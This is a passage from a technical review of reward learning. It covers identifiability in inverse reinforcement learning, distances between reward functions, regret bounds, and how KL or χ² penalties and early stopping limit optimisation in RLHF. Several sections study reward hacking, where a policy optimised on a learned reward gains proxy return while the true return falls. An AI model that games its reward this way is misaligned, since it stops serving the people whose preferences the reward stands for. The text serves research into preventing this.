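The "if" part follows from the calculations above. For the "only if" part, J(π) is a sum over transitions of each reward times the discounted number of times π is expected to make that transition, so J is a linear function of these counts. The counts that policies can produce fill a region with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Two linear functions can rank all the points of such a region in the same order only if, on that region, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 400 entries. S′-redistribution accounts for 360 dimensions and potential shaping for another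 10, which leaves 30 that affect the ranking of policies. The theorem is also the basis for the distances between reward functions that researchers use to bound regret.

A weaker condition is enough for two reward functions to have the same optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when there is a function ψ such that

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s) for every s and a,

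with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under R₁. Here ψ(s) is the value of state s under R₂. Optimal actions must reach it and all others must fall short, but by how much does not matter.

Suppose the commuter can also go straight home with nothing, which is worth 0. Walking on is best at 2.7, and bread comes second at 2. If bread were worth −5, walking on would still be optimal, but going home with nothing would come second. A program that found only the second-best policy would then send her home without food. Because reinforcement learning programs do not always find the best policy, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering.

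### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues use these results to compare sources of data. They treat a source as a function f that turns a reward function into data. Reward functions that produce the same data form a group. Even with unlimited data, a learner can only find out which group contains R⋆.

A use of the learned reward, such as computing an optimal policy, is also a function, g. It has its own groups, within which any reward function gives the same result. The data are good enough for the use if

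f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂),

so that every group of f lies inside a group of g. Ambiguity is also inherited. S′-redistribution leaves Q⋆ unchanged, so no policy computed from Q⋆ can show how a person's reward is divided among the possible next states.

The table lists what a learner with a correct model of the human and unlimited data still cannot determine. "Noisy" comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a fragment is any finite stretch of behaviour.

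| Data | Changes in the reward that would not show |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy that takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution |
| MCE policy | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of events | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states, changes to unreachable transitions |
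| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling, changes to impossible transitions and, in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero |

Potential shaping lowers Q⋆(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s. The Boltzmann-rational model depends only on differences between actions in the same state, so the shift cancels, and the soft values of the MCE model shift in the same way. In both models, a learner that knows β or α can detect a change in the reward's scale, because doubling the reward makes the agent choose suboptimal actions less often.

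Optimal behaviour reveals much less about a reward function than behaviour that includes mistakes. It reveals even less when someone has several equally good options and always takes the same one. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner cannot always work out from such behaviour which policies are optimal.

Noise also helps when the learner sees comparisons. If the commuter never makes a mistake, her answers show only that she prefers dinner to bread and bread to nothing. They would be the same if dinner were worth 2.3 instead of 4, but then walking on would be worth only 1.55 and she should buy bread. Noisy answers would differ, because she would choose a walk that ends in dinner over bread 83% of the time if dinner is worth 4, but only 52% of the time if it is worth 2.3. Skalse and colleagues point out that this information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, so a learner that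 assumes the wrong form will misread it. Questions about gambles avoid this problem. If she had to choose between certain bread and a 3/4 chance of dinner, her answer would distinguish the two values without any noise.

Two data sources can also complement each other. For example, Q-values change under potential shaping but not under S′-redistribution, while the returns of complete trajectories change under S′-redistribution but not under some forms of potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces ambiguity whenever each distinguishes some reward functions that the other does not. They add that most sources have similar kinds of ambiguity within a single environment, and that data from several environments may reduce it more.

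### When the environment changes

If two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy, or the same maximal causal entropy (MCE) policy, they differ only by changes that preserve the ordering of policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that a learner with the correct model of the human therefore recovers the true ordering. But this guarantee holds only for the transition function τ and discount factor γ of the training environment, because S′-redistribution depends on τ and potential shaping depends on γ.

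The commuter's turns at the junction fit both bread at 2 with dinner at 4, and bread at 1 with dinner at 2.52. Potential shaping, with a potential of 1 at the junction and 1.11 at the entrance, followed by an S′-redistribution at the door, turns the first pair into the second. If the chance of a table falls to one half, the rewards after potential shaping alone still correctly favour buying bread. The redistribution makes the second pair favour dinner, because it balanced the two outcomes for a 3/4 chance of a table.

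Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any state and action whose transition probabilities change, and for any value one chooses, some reward function fits the old data and gives that state and action the chosen expected reward in the new environment. For example, if the old data require an average reward of 3 when the chance of a table is 3/4, rewards of −4 for dinner and 24 for going home hungry fit, but they average 10 when the chance is one half. Rewards of 16 and −36 also fit, but they average −10 when the chance is one half.

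Skalse and Abate show that after even the smallest change in the transition function τ, reward functions that fit the old data equally well can order policies in opposite, or almost opposite, ways. In their example, an agent on a slippery grid that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If leftward moves have the opposite rewards, the two functions give the same average reward for every action. Once the floor is no longer slippery, the agent always moves straight, so the first function gives a higher reward for going right and the second for going left.

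When τ changes only slightly, a large change in the average reward requires extreme rewards. If the chance of a table falls from 0.75 to 0.74, raising the average from 3 to 10 takes a reward of −172 for dinner and 528 for going hungry. If both rewards lie between −5 and 5, the same change in τ moves the average by at most 0.1. But a learner that relies on this limit is making an assumption about the true reward, which raises the question of realizability again.

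Potential shaping causes the same kind of problem when the discount factor changes. Suppose the restaurant entrance has a potential of −5 and everything else has a potential of 0. The commuter's reward is now −4.5 for the walk, 9 for dinner and 5 for going home hungry. With γ = 0.9, walking on is still worth 2.7. With γ = 0.8, it is worth 1.9 under these rewards and 2.4 under the true ones, so bread at 2 is better under the shaped rewards but worse under the true ones. In general, if the discount factor changes from γ₁ to γ₂, a potential of X at the entrance shifts the value of walking on relative to bread by (γ₁ − γ₂)X, and X can be arbitrarily large.

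Some researchers let the reward depend only on the state and the action. This rules out S′-redistribution on its own, but some ambiguity remains. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe it exactly for the MCE model. The rewards that fit a policy π are

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(S′)],

where v can be any function of the state. With n states, this leaves n numbers undetermined. Each choice of v corresponds to a different belief about how good it is to be in each state, and the policy contains no information about which belief is right.

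The simplest choice is v = 0. With α = 1, the commuter walks on 79% of the time, so her reward would be log 0.79 = −0.24 for walking on and log 0.21 = −1.56 for turning off. This function gives more reward to the action she takes more often. It reproduces her behaviour perfectly until her circumstances change. If the restaurant closes its kitchen, a program that uses this function will still walk on 79% of the time, whereas the MCE model with her true rewards predicts 20%.

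### Watching the same person in different environments

Changing the environment can also help if the learner observes the person's choices in the new environment. Suppose the commuter is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and the walk and going home hungry are both worth 0. Her choices with a 3/4 chance of a table gave one equation, 0.675 × dinner − bread = 0.7. If the chance is 1/2, her choices give a second equation, 0.45 × dinner − bread = −0.2. Solving the two equations gives 4 for dinner and 2 for bread.

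Cao and colleagues prove a general version for the MCE model. If a learner sees the policies for the same reward function under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, it can recover the reward function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of potential shaping. Recovery fails if shaping with one potential in the first environment can have the same effect as shaping with another potential in the second. In the notation above, the equation

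v(s) − γ₁ E₁[v(S′)] = w(s) − γ₂ E₂[w(S′)] for every s and a

must have no solutions except constant v and w.

The result assumes that each state and action has the same reward in both environments. This is false if the commuter's reward is assigned to opening the restaurant door, because opening it is worth 3 on average with one chance of getting a table and 2 with the other. The learner would have to assign the reward to eating at the table instead. The data may also come from different people. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers two experts in different environments and assumes they have exactly the same reward function.

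Demonstrations are expensive, so it matters which environments the learner observes. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose from a fixed set. For each environment P, a matrix H_P measures how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to a change in each part of the reward. If the response is zero, as it is for potential shaping, no number of demonstrations in P can help. The learner adds up the matrices of the environments it has used so far to get H, and next picks the environment with the largest

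‖ H^(−1/2) H_P H^(−1/2) ‖,

which is the one that would reveal most about what it does not yet know. (Where H has no inverse, they use a pseudoinverse.) Before this, the learner goes through all the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, on which the matrices depend.

Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in the worst environment in the set then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many dimensions of the reward the environments can jointly reveal, not on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, dimensions that none of the available environments reveal may cause additional loss, which more demonstrations cannot remove.

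The experiments tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations from a set of 10 environments and then faced 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the "even" sets, all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the "uneven" sets some were much more unusual than others.

| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
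|---|---|---|
| Active choice without the initial round | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with the initial round | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Actions copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the improvement on the even sets comes from using several environments rather than one, and choosing them actively makes a clear difference only on the uneven sets. A reward function learned in a single environment did worse in new environments than copying the expert's actions. The ambiguity therefore matters in practice as well as in worst-case proofs.

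In a second test, with 100 random mazes, active choice without the initial round needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares within reach are equally good. In both tests, the simulated expert behaved exactly as the learner assumed, with a known level of randomness, so the results show how well the method resolves ambiguity when the human model is right.

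### When people do not discount exponentially

The discussion so far has assumed that both the person and the program that uses the learned reward discount exponentially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people who do not. In its example, a person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Joining a gym has reward −1, exercising one step later has reward −16, and the benefits one step after that have reward 30. Before joining, the person values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. At the gym, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they prefer to go home.

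Such a person's behaviour depends on how they deal with their own changes of mind. A resolute person joins and exercises as planned. A naïve person, like the commuter, joins expecting to exercise and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. With exponential discounting, all three would act the same way.

Skalse and Abate define a noisy version of each type, modelled on Boltzmann rationality, and analyse environments that always end after a limited number of steps. For naïve and sophisticated people, behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping, which again lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. The modified rewards have no simple formula, so one has to calculate them backwards from the final step, and the result depends on the transition probabilities.

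This ambiguity does not prevent a program from predicting what the person will do in the same environment. But a program meant to help the person might reasonably use exponential discounting to decide what would be best for them, because it is the only kind that never leads to such changes of mind. Skalse and Abate prove that in almost every environment the data are too ambiguous to support that decision, even if the program knows exactly how the person discounts. Their theorem excludes only the case where the person's discount for the first step equals γ.

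Suppose the commuter discounts hyperbolically, so that a reward one step away counts half. Bread is worth 2 to her now and the restaurant is worth 3 one step later, so walking on is worth 3/2 = 1.5 and she buys bread. She would behave the same way if the walk were worth 1 to her and the restaurant 1, because walking on would still be worth 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, walking on is worth 2.7 under the true rewards and 1.9 under the alternative. A program that learned the alternative would therefore rate buying bread as the right choice, although walking on is better under the true rewards.

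## How much error in the reward a policy can tolerate

Skalse and Abate proved that only potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling of a reward function preserve its ranking of all policies. A reward function learned from limited data, or with a wrong model of human behaviour, will almost always differ from the true one in other ways too. How much those differences matter depends on their size, where they occur and how hard a program optimises the learned reward.

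### Distances between reward functions

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* why Euclidean distance is a misleading measure of error in a reward, though it is the obvious one. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two rewards of every transition. It can be large for rewards that rank all policies alike, such as R and 100R, and small for rewards that rank them in opposite orders, such as εR and −εR for a small positive ε. If bread is worth 2 to the commuter and dinner 4, R and 100R are 443 apart, while 0.01R and −0.01R are only 0.09 apart, even though a program that maximised −0.01R would always give her the worst evening it could.

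A better distance would be zero for reward functions that differ only in form. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that such a distance must be a pseudometric, which, unlike a metric, can be zero for two different things.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first puts each reward function into a standard form,

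C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently at random. This removes potential shaping. If someone has shaped the reward with a potential Φ, the reward for a step from s to s′ has fallen by Φ(s), but so has the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts. The term with R(s′, A, S′) cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term cancels the constant that remains. The second step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions, which makes scale irrelevant. The EPIC distance is

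√((1 − ρ)/2),

so it is 0 for perfectly correlated functions, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

EPIC does not depend on the transition function, so it can reveal errors that a test in one environment would miss. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but a program learns the order A, C, B. The program correctly goes to A while A is reachable, but when A becomes unreachable, it goes to C instead of B.

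The drawback is that EPIC evaluates rewards on impossible transitions. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data contain such a step, so a learned reward function gives it an arbitrary value. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose more realistic transitions:

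C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ].

Here S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. The last term still pairs states that may not follow each other, but these pairs are close to possible transitions. DARD then computes the same correlation distance as EPIC. In simulations of navigation and a robot arm, it predicted the performance of learned rewards better than EPIC did.

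Neither standard form removes S′-redistribution. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, does. It is a family of distances with three steps. One member starts by choosing any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and computing its expected return V(s) from each state. It then replaces the reward with

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) ] − V(s),

which is how much better action a is than the fixed policy's usual behaviour in state s. Next, it divides c(R) by its own size, which removes scale. Finally, it measures the ordinary distance between the results.

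Suppose the commuter can walk on, buy bread or go straight home, worth 2.7, 2 and 0. A policy that picks among them at random has a V of 1.57. Subtracting V gives 1.13, 0.43 and −1.57, and dividing these by their Euclidean norm gives standardised rewards of 0.57, 0.22 and −0.79. If a learner assigns 1 to bread and 2.52 to dinner, the STARC distance from the true reward is 0.17. If it assigns −5 to bread but the correct value to dinner, the distance is 1.36, out of a maximum of 2. Walking on is optimal under all three reward functions, but the distances differ because STARC is sensitive to the whole ranking.

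Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance d bounds regret from both sides. If policy π₂ has at least as high a return as π₁ under the learned reward R̂, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂),

where J is the true expected return and U is a constant that depends on the environment and the chosen version of the distance. There is also a positive constant L such that some pair of policies loses at least L · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂). A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low regret in the worst case. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by constant factors.

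| Distance | Changes it ignores | Bound on regret from above | Bound on regret from below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | None | Only in absolute terms | No |
| EPIC | Scaling, potential shaping | Yes, relative to the size of the reward function | No |
| DARD | Scaling, potential shaping | None proved | No |
| STARC | Scaling, potential shaping, S′-redistribution | Yes, relative to the range of returns | Yes |

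The EPIC bound can be very loose. For optimal policies, Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most

16K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and K measures how well the chosen distribution of transitions covers the ones those policies make. For a uniform distribution with 10 states and 4 actions, K can be as large as 400, and with γ = 0.9 the number in front of ‖R‖₂ · D is then 64,000. The size of R can also be enormous when little is at stake. Rewards of −172 for dinner and 528 for going home hungry still make walking on worth 2.7 to the commuter.

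Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance that ignores the environment can give a lower bound on regret. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same, so even opposite reward functions cause no regret. DARD uses the environment, but Skalse and colleagues construct a loop of three states in which two reward functions agree on every possible transition and still have a positive DARD distance, because impossible transitions affect the last term of its formula.

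They also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same norms. A better choice of norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. Estimates in large environments are less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, a STARC distance that should have been 0 was estimated at 0.90, while the distance to the exact opposite of the true reward was estimated at 1.71. Sampling noise inflated the small distances, but the order of the reward functions was still correct.

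### When the error is small everywhere

A simpler bound requires no standard form. Suppose the learned reward R̂ differs from the true reward R by at most ε on every transition. Write Ĵ for expected return under R̂. An error of ε at every step, discounted, adds up to ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ), so for every policy π

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

Let π⋆ be the truly optimal policy and π̂ the optimal policy for R̂. The regret of π̂ splits into three parts:

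J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle part is at most zero, because π̂ is the best policy under R̂. Each of the others is at most ε/(1 − γ), so

regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the regret is at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so a loss of 2 is small unless the returns of the best and worst policies differ by only a few points.

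No better general bound is possible. Suppose an agent chooses between the same two actions forever. Their true rewards are 0.02 and 0, but the learned reward is 0.01 for both. The agent is then indifferent and may pick the worse action every time, losing 0.02 in reward per step, or 2 in total after discounting.

The argument holds for any transition function, so a reward function that is accurate on every transition, including currently impossible ones, remains safe when the environment changes. It also holds if R̂ is close to R only after potential shaping or rescaling, with ε measured on the scale of R. But the bound limits only the absolute size of the loss. In the example of 0.01R and −0.01R, it correctly implies that the loss is small when measured by 0.01R, although the commuter loses everything they could have gained.

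### When only the average error is small

Developers usually test a learned reward function on held-out data. This measures the average error on that kind of data, and a low average error is a much weaker guarantee than a limit on every error.

Suppose a transition makes up 1 in 10,000 of the training data, and the learner overestimates its reward by 1 but gets every other reward exactly right. The average error is then 0.0001. A policy that makes this transition at every step can lose up to 1 per step, or a discounted total of up to 100 when γ = 0.99. If the error were instead 0.0001 on every transition, the average would be the same but the regret would be at most 0.02.

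To see what protection the average does give, let D be the distribution of transitions in the training data, δ the average error under D, and μ(π) the discounted share of its time that policy π spends on each transition. Suppose π makes no transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the data, so that μ(π) ≤ K · D everywhere. Then

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) Σ μ(π) |R̂ − R| ≤ Kδ/(1 − γ).

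The rare transition has K = 10,000, which turns the average error of 0.0001 back into 1 per step. Applying the inequality to both policies in the earlier three-part sum gives

regret ≤ (K⋆ + K̂) δ/(1 − γ),

where K⋆ belongs to π⋆ and K̂ to π̂. More data of the same kind can reduce δ but does not change how well the data cover a given policy. If π̂ makes a transition that never occurs in the data, K̂ is infinite and there is no bound at all.

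Underestimated rewards matter only along the path of the best policy, π⋆, where they can make a program abandon it, while overestimated rewards matter only along the path of π̂, the policy found by optimising the learned reward. Data from a competent person probably cover π⋆ well. But nobody can collect data on π̂ in advance, because it depends on the learned reward, and optimisation tends to favour transitions whose rewards are overestimated.

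The same problem occurs in learned simulators. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, warn that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average but fail on one transition that a policy learns to make repeatedly. They look for the policy whose simulated return differs most from its real return, then gather more data in the states it visits. They prove that this search is itself a reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the simulator's local error. In experiments on continuous control, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter most to policies. They also propose it for learned rewards in RLHF, where people would have to judge behaviour they have not yet seen.

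### Hackable rewards

A stricter requirement would be that optimising the learned reward can never make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies has

J(π) < J(π′) and Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′),

so that moving from π′ to π raises the learned return but lowers the true one. Otherwise the two functions are unhackable.

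A learned reward of 1 for bread and 2.52 for dinner ranks the commuter's three options correctly but is still hackable. A policy that walks on two evenings out of three and goes straight home on the third is worth 1.8 to her, less than the 2 she gets from always buying bread. Under the learned reward, the mixed policy is worth 1.13 and always buying bread is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is nearly unavoidable. On the set of all policies, two unhackable reward functions must rank every policy identically, unless one of them is trivial and gives all policies the same return. The proof is short if an agent can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. If R and R̂ are unhackable and neither is trivial, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. The agent can follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. For any policy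 π, there is a mixture λ = α with the same return as π under R, and a mixture λ = β with the same return as π under R̂. If α is less than β, any mixture between the two has a higher return than π under R and a lower return under R̂, which contradicts unhackability. The same contradiction arises if α is greater than β. So α = β for every policy, and both functions rank policies by this number.

Like the theorem on rankings, the proof for agents without such a memory relies on return being linear in a policy's discounted visit counts. The theorem holds for any set that contains some policy and all policies sufficiently close to it, so it still holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

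A non-trivial learned reward is therefore hackable unless it differs from the true one only by changes that leave the ranking intact. The harm from hacking is limited, however, when every error is at most ε, because a change of policy that raises the learned return can then lower the true return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It also counts behaviour with a low learned return and a high true return, which is rarely dangerous. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change by accident.

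With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs do exist. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone is unhackable if the robot's choice of rooms is never random. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the robot can act randomly, the attic-and-bedroom reward becomes hackable too, because cleaning the attic half the time earns more than always cleaning the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the kitchen.

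Skalse and colleagues stated that every finite set containing two policies that behave differently allows such a pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a missing condition. If the policies' visit counts all lie on one straight line, as when they differ only in how often the commuter buys bread rather than walking on, return can only rise or fall along that line. Any two non-trivial reward functions then agree completely or are hackable. The paper's main contribution is a similar theorem about errors in the transition function. On large sets of policies, planning with a wrong transition function can almost always reverse the order of two policies, and restricting the set to finitely many policies does not always prevent this. But the paper derives a planning horizon within which reversals larger than a chosen size cannot happen.

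Restricting the unhackability requirement to a very small set of policies makes it achievable but much weaker. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves unhackability for just two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for a repaired reward. For this pair, unhackability means only that the optimal policy is no worse than the reference.

### Rewards that leave something out

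Skalse and colleagues describe a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about reward functions that, as in the attic example, leave out some of the features a person cares about. Optimising such a reward makes the true reward arbitrarily low if each additional unit of a feature adds less value than the last, and if increasing one feature takes away more and more from the others.

In a simplified version, a household robot divides ten hours a week between cleaning and cooking. Its owner values x hours of cleaning and y hours of cooking at log x + log y, but the learned reward is only log x. If the robot starts with two hours of cleaning, the true value is 2.77. As the robot optimises the learned reward, it moves hours from cooking to cleaning, and the true value rises to 3.22 at five hours each and then falls. At 9.9 hours of cleaning the true value is −0.01, and it falls without limit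 as cooking time approaches zero.

Leaving cooking out of the reward does harm only because more cleaning takes time from cooking. If the omitted part of the reward is never larger than ε, the bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) limits that harm. Without such a limit, the model gives no positive guarantee for full optimisation. But the robot's first few changes improved matters, so stopping early might help.

### Stopping before the reward misleads

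Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when to stop optimising a learned reward. They represent each policy by the list η of its discounted visit counts, one for each state-action pair. The possible lists form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and optimisation moves through it in the direction that most increases the learned return.

Let θ be the angle between the true and learned rewards, after removing the parts that do not affect any comparison of policies. This angle is a STARC distance. If θ is less than 90 degrees and optimisation starts inside the solid, the true return rises at first. When the path hits a face, it turns to follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true return. Each later turn brings the path closer to a right angle with the learned reward, so the true return becomes more likely to start falling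 as optimisation continues.

If a step makes an angle φ with the learned reward, it can make an angle of up to φ + θ with the true one. The true return cannot fall as long as this sum is at most 90 degrees. In terms of quantities that a program can compute, it should stop before the first step where

(gain in Ĵ) / (distance moved in η) < sin θ · ‖R̂‖,

with ‖R̂‖ measured after the same removal. If the rewards are up to 30 degrees apart, for example, the program should stop once it gains less than half as much per unit of distance as it would by moving straight in the direction of the learned reward.

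Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rule prevents the true return from falling, provided that θ is an upper limit on the angle. If the gain per unit of distance only decreases, as it does in steepest ascent, the rule also finds the point on the path with the best worst-case return. If θ is too small, the result can be as bad as full optimisation.

In experiments on small grids, trees and random environments, full optimisation made the true return rise and then fall in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented this every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule stops optimisation as soon as the return could fall under any reward function within the angle, even though it would still have risen under most of the others. The method suits applications where avoiding a decline matters more than the lost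 improvement, and where the policy's visit counts can be estimated.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

RLHF commonly limits optimisation with a penalty. Liu and colleagues give the standard objective, which is to maximise

E[R̂] − λ · D(π ‖ π_ref),

where D is the KL divergence, π_ref is the language model before this stage of training and λ is the strength of the penalty. The aim is to keep the model from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. For a single response y, the optimal solution is

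π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R̂(y)/λ).

The penalty therefore limits how much more often the new policy produces a response than the old one did, which is the ratio that K measures. But the limit depends on the learned reward. If the learner overrates a response by 5λ, that response becomes about 148 times as likely, relative to correctly rated responses, as it would have been with an accurate reward.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when this is enough. They write the learned reward as R̂ = R + X, where X is the error, and look at how often extreme errors occur under π_ref. The distribution of X is heavy-tailed if the probability that X exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

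Suppose the error has a heavy tail, so that under π_ref it exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a policy behaves like π_ref except that it produces errors above t with probability 1/t. When t is 100, this policy raises the average error by more than 1 with a KL divergence from π_ref of 0.08. When t is 10,000, it does so with a divergence of only 0.002. The policy can therefore gain learned reward while staying very close to π_ref, by producing enormous errors very rarely. If the tail is light, so that the error exceeds t with probability exp(−t), any policy that raises the average error by 1 must have a divergence of at least 0.31.

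Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high learned reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from π_ref. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies get no more true reward than π_ref in the limit. The proof applies to settings like text generation, where each action has a deterministic result and the reward depends only on the finished text. It shows that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to make both the learned reward and the divergence grow large.

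Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the expected true reward grow without limit. The result requires independence. Suppose the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and errors occur only for mediocre responses, those with true rewards between −1 and 1, where the errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all responses with a very high learned reward are then mediocre ones with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues put the average true reward of these responses at 0 in the limit. The correct value is 1, because selection favours the best of the mediocre responses, but the average true reward stays finite with either value.

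To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The rewards of Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did those of a smaller model on random text. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these in 1% of its outputs would have a divergence of 13.35, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors. Since optimising learned rewards too far still makes results worse, they suspect that errors and true rewards are not independent. A bounded reward function would rule out the heavy-tailed problem, but the bound can itself misspecify the objective. For example, a stock-trading program with a capped reward would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

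In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) replace independence with a condition that developers can more plausibly meet. They require the learned and true rewards to have a positive correlation r over the states and actions of a base policy, such as typical human driving or the language model before RLHF. The two rewards may differ by any amount outside that behaviour. They define reward hacking as ending up with a lower true return than the base policy, and prove that a suitable penalty guarantees a higher one.

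The penalty uses the χ² divergence instead of KL. If μ₀ and μ are the shares of time that the base policy and the new policy spend on each state and action,

χ² = E₀[ (μ/μ₀ − 1)² ],

where E₀ is the average under the base policy. To see why it works, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let g be the new policy's gain in average learned reward per step. Split the true reward into r times the learned reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The first part contributes r · g. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder can take away only a limited amount, so

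true gain ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

This lower bound is positive whenever g > √(1 − r²) · √χ². If r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a learned gain of 0.7 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.13, but a learned gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain. The condition has the same geometry as the early-stopping rule, with r as the cosine of an angle, √(1 − r²) as its sine and √χ² as a distance from the base policy.

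The choice of divergence matters for rare behaviour. A policy that always makes a transition the base policy makes once in 10,000 steps has a KL divergence of 9.2 but a χ² divergence of 9,999. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence falls from 0.08 to 0.002 as the errors become rarer and larger, while the χ² divergence rises from about 100 to about 10,000. The argument holds only if the rewards have finite variance under the base policy, which excludes the most extreme tails.

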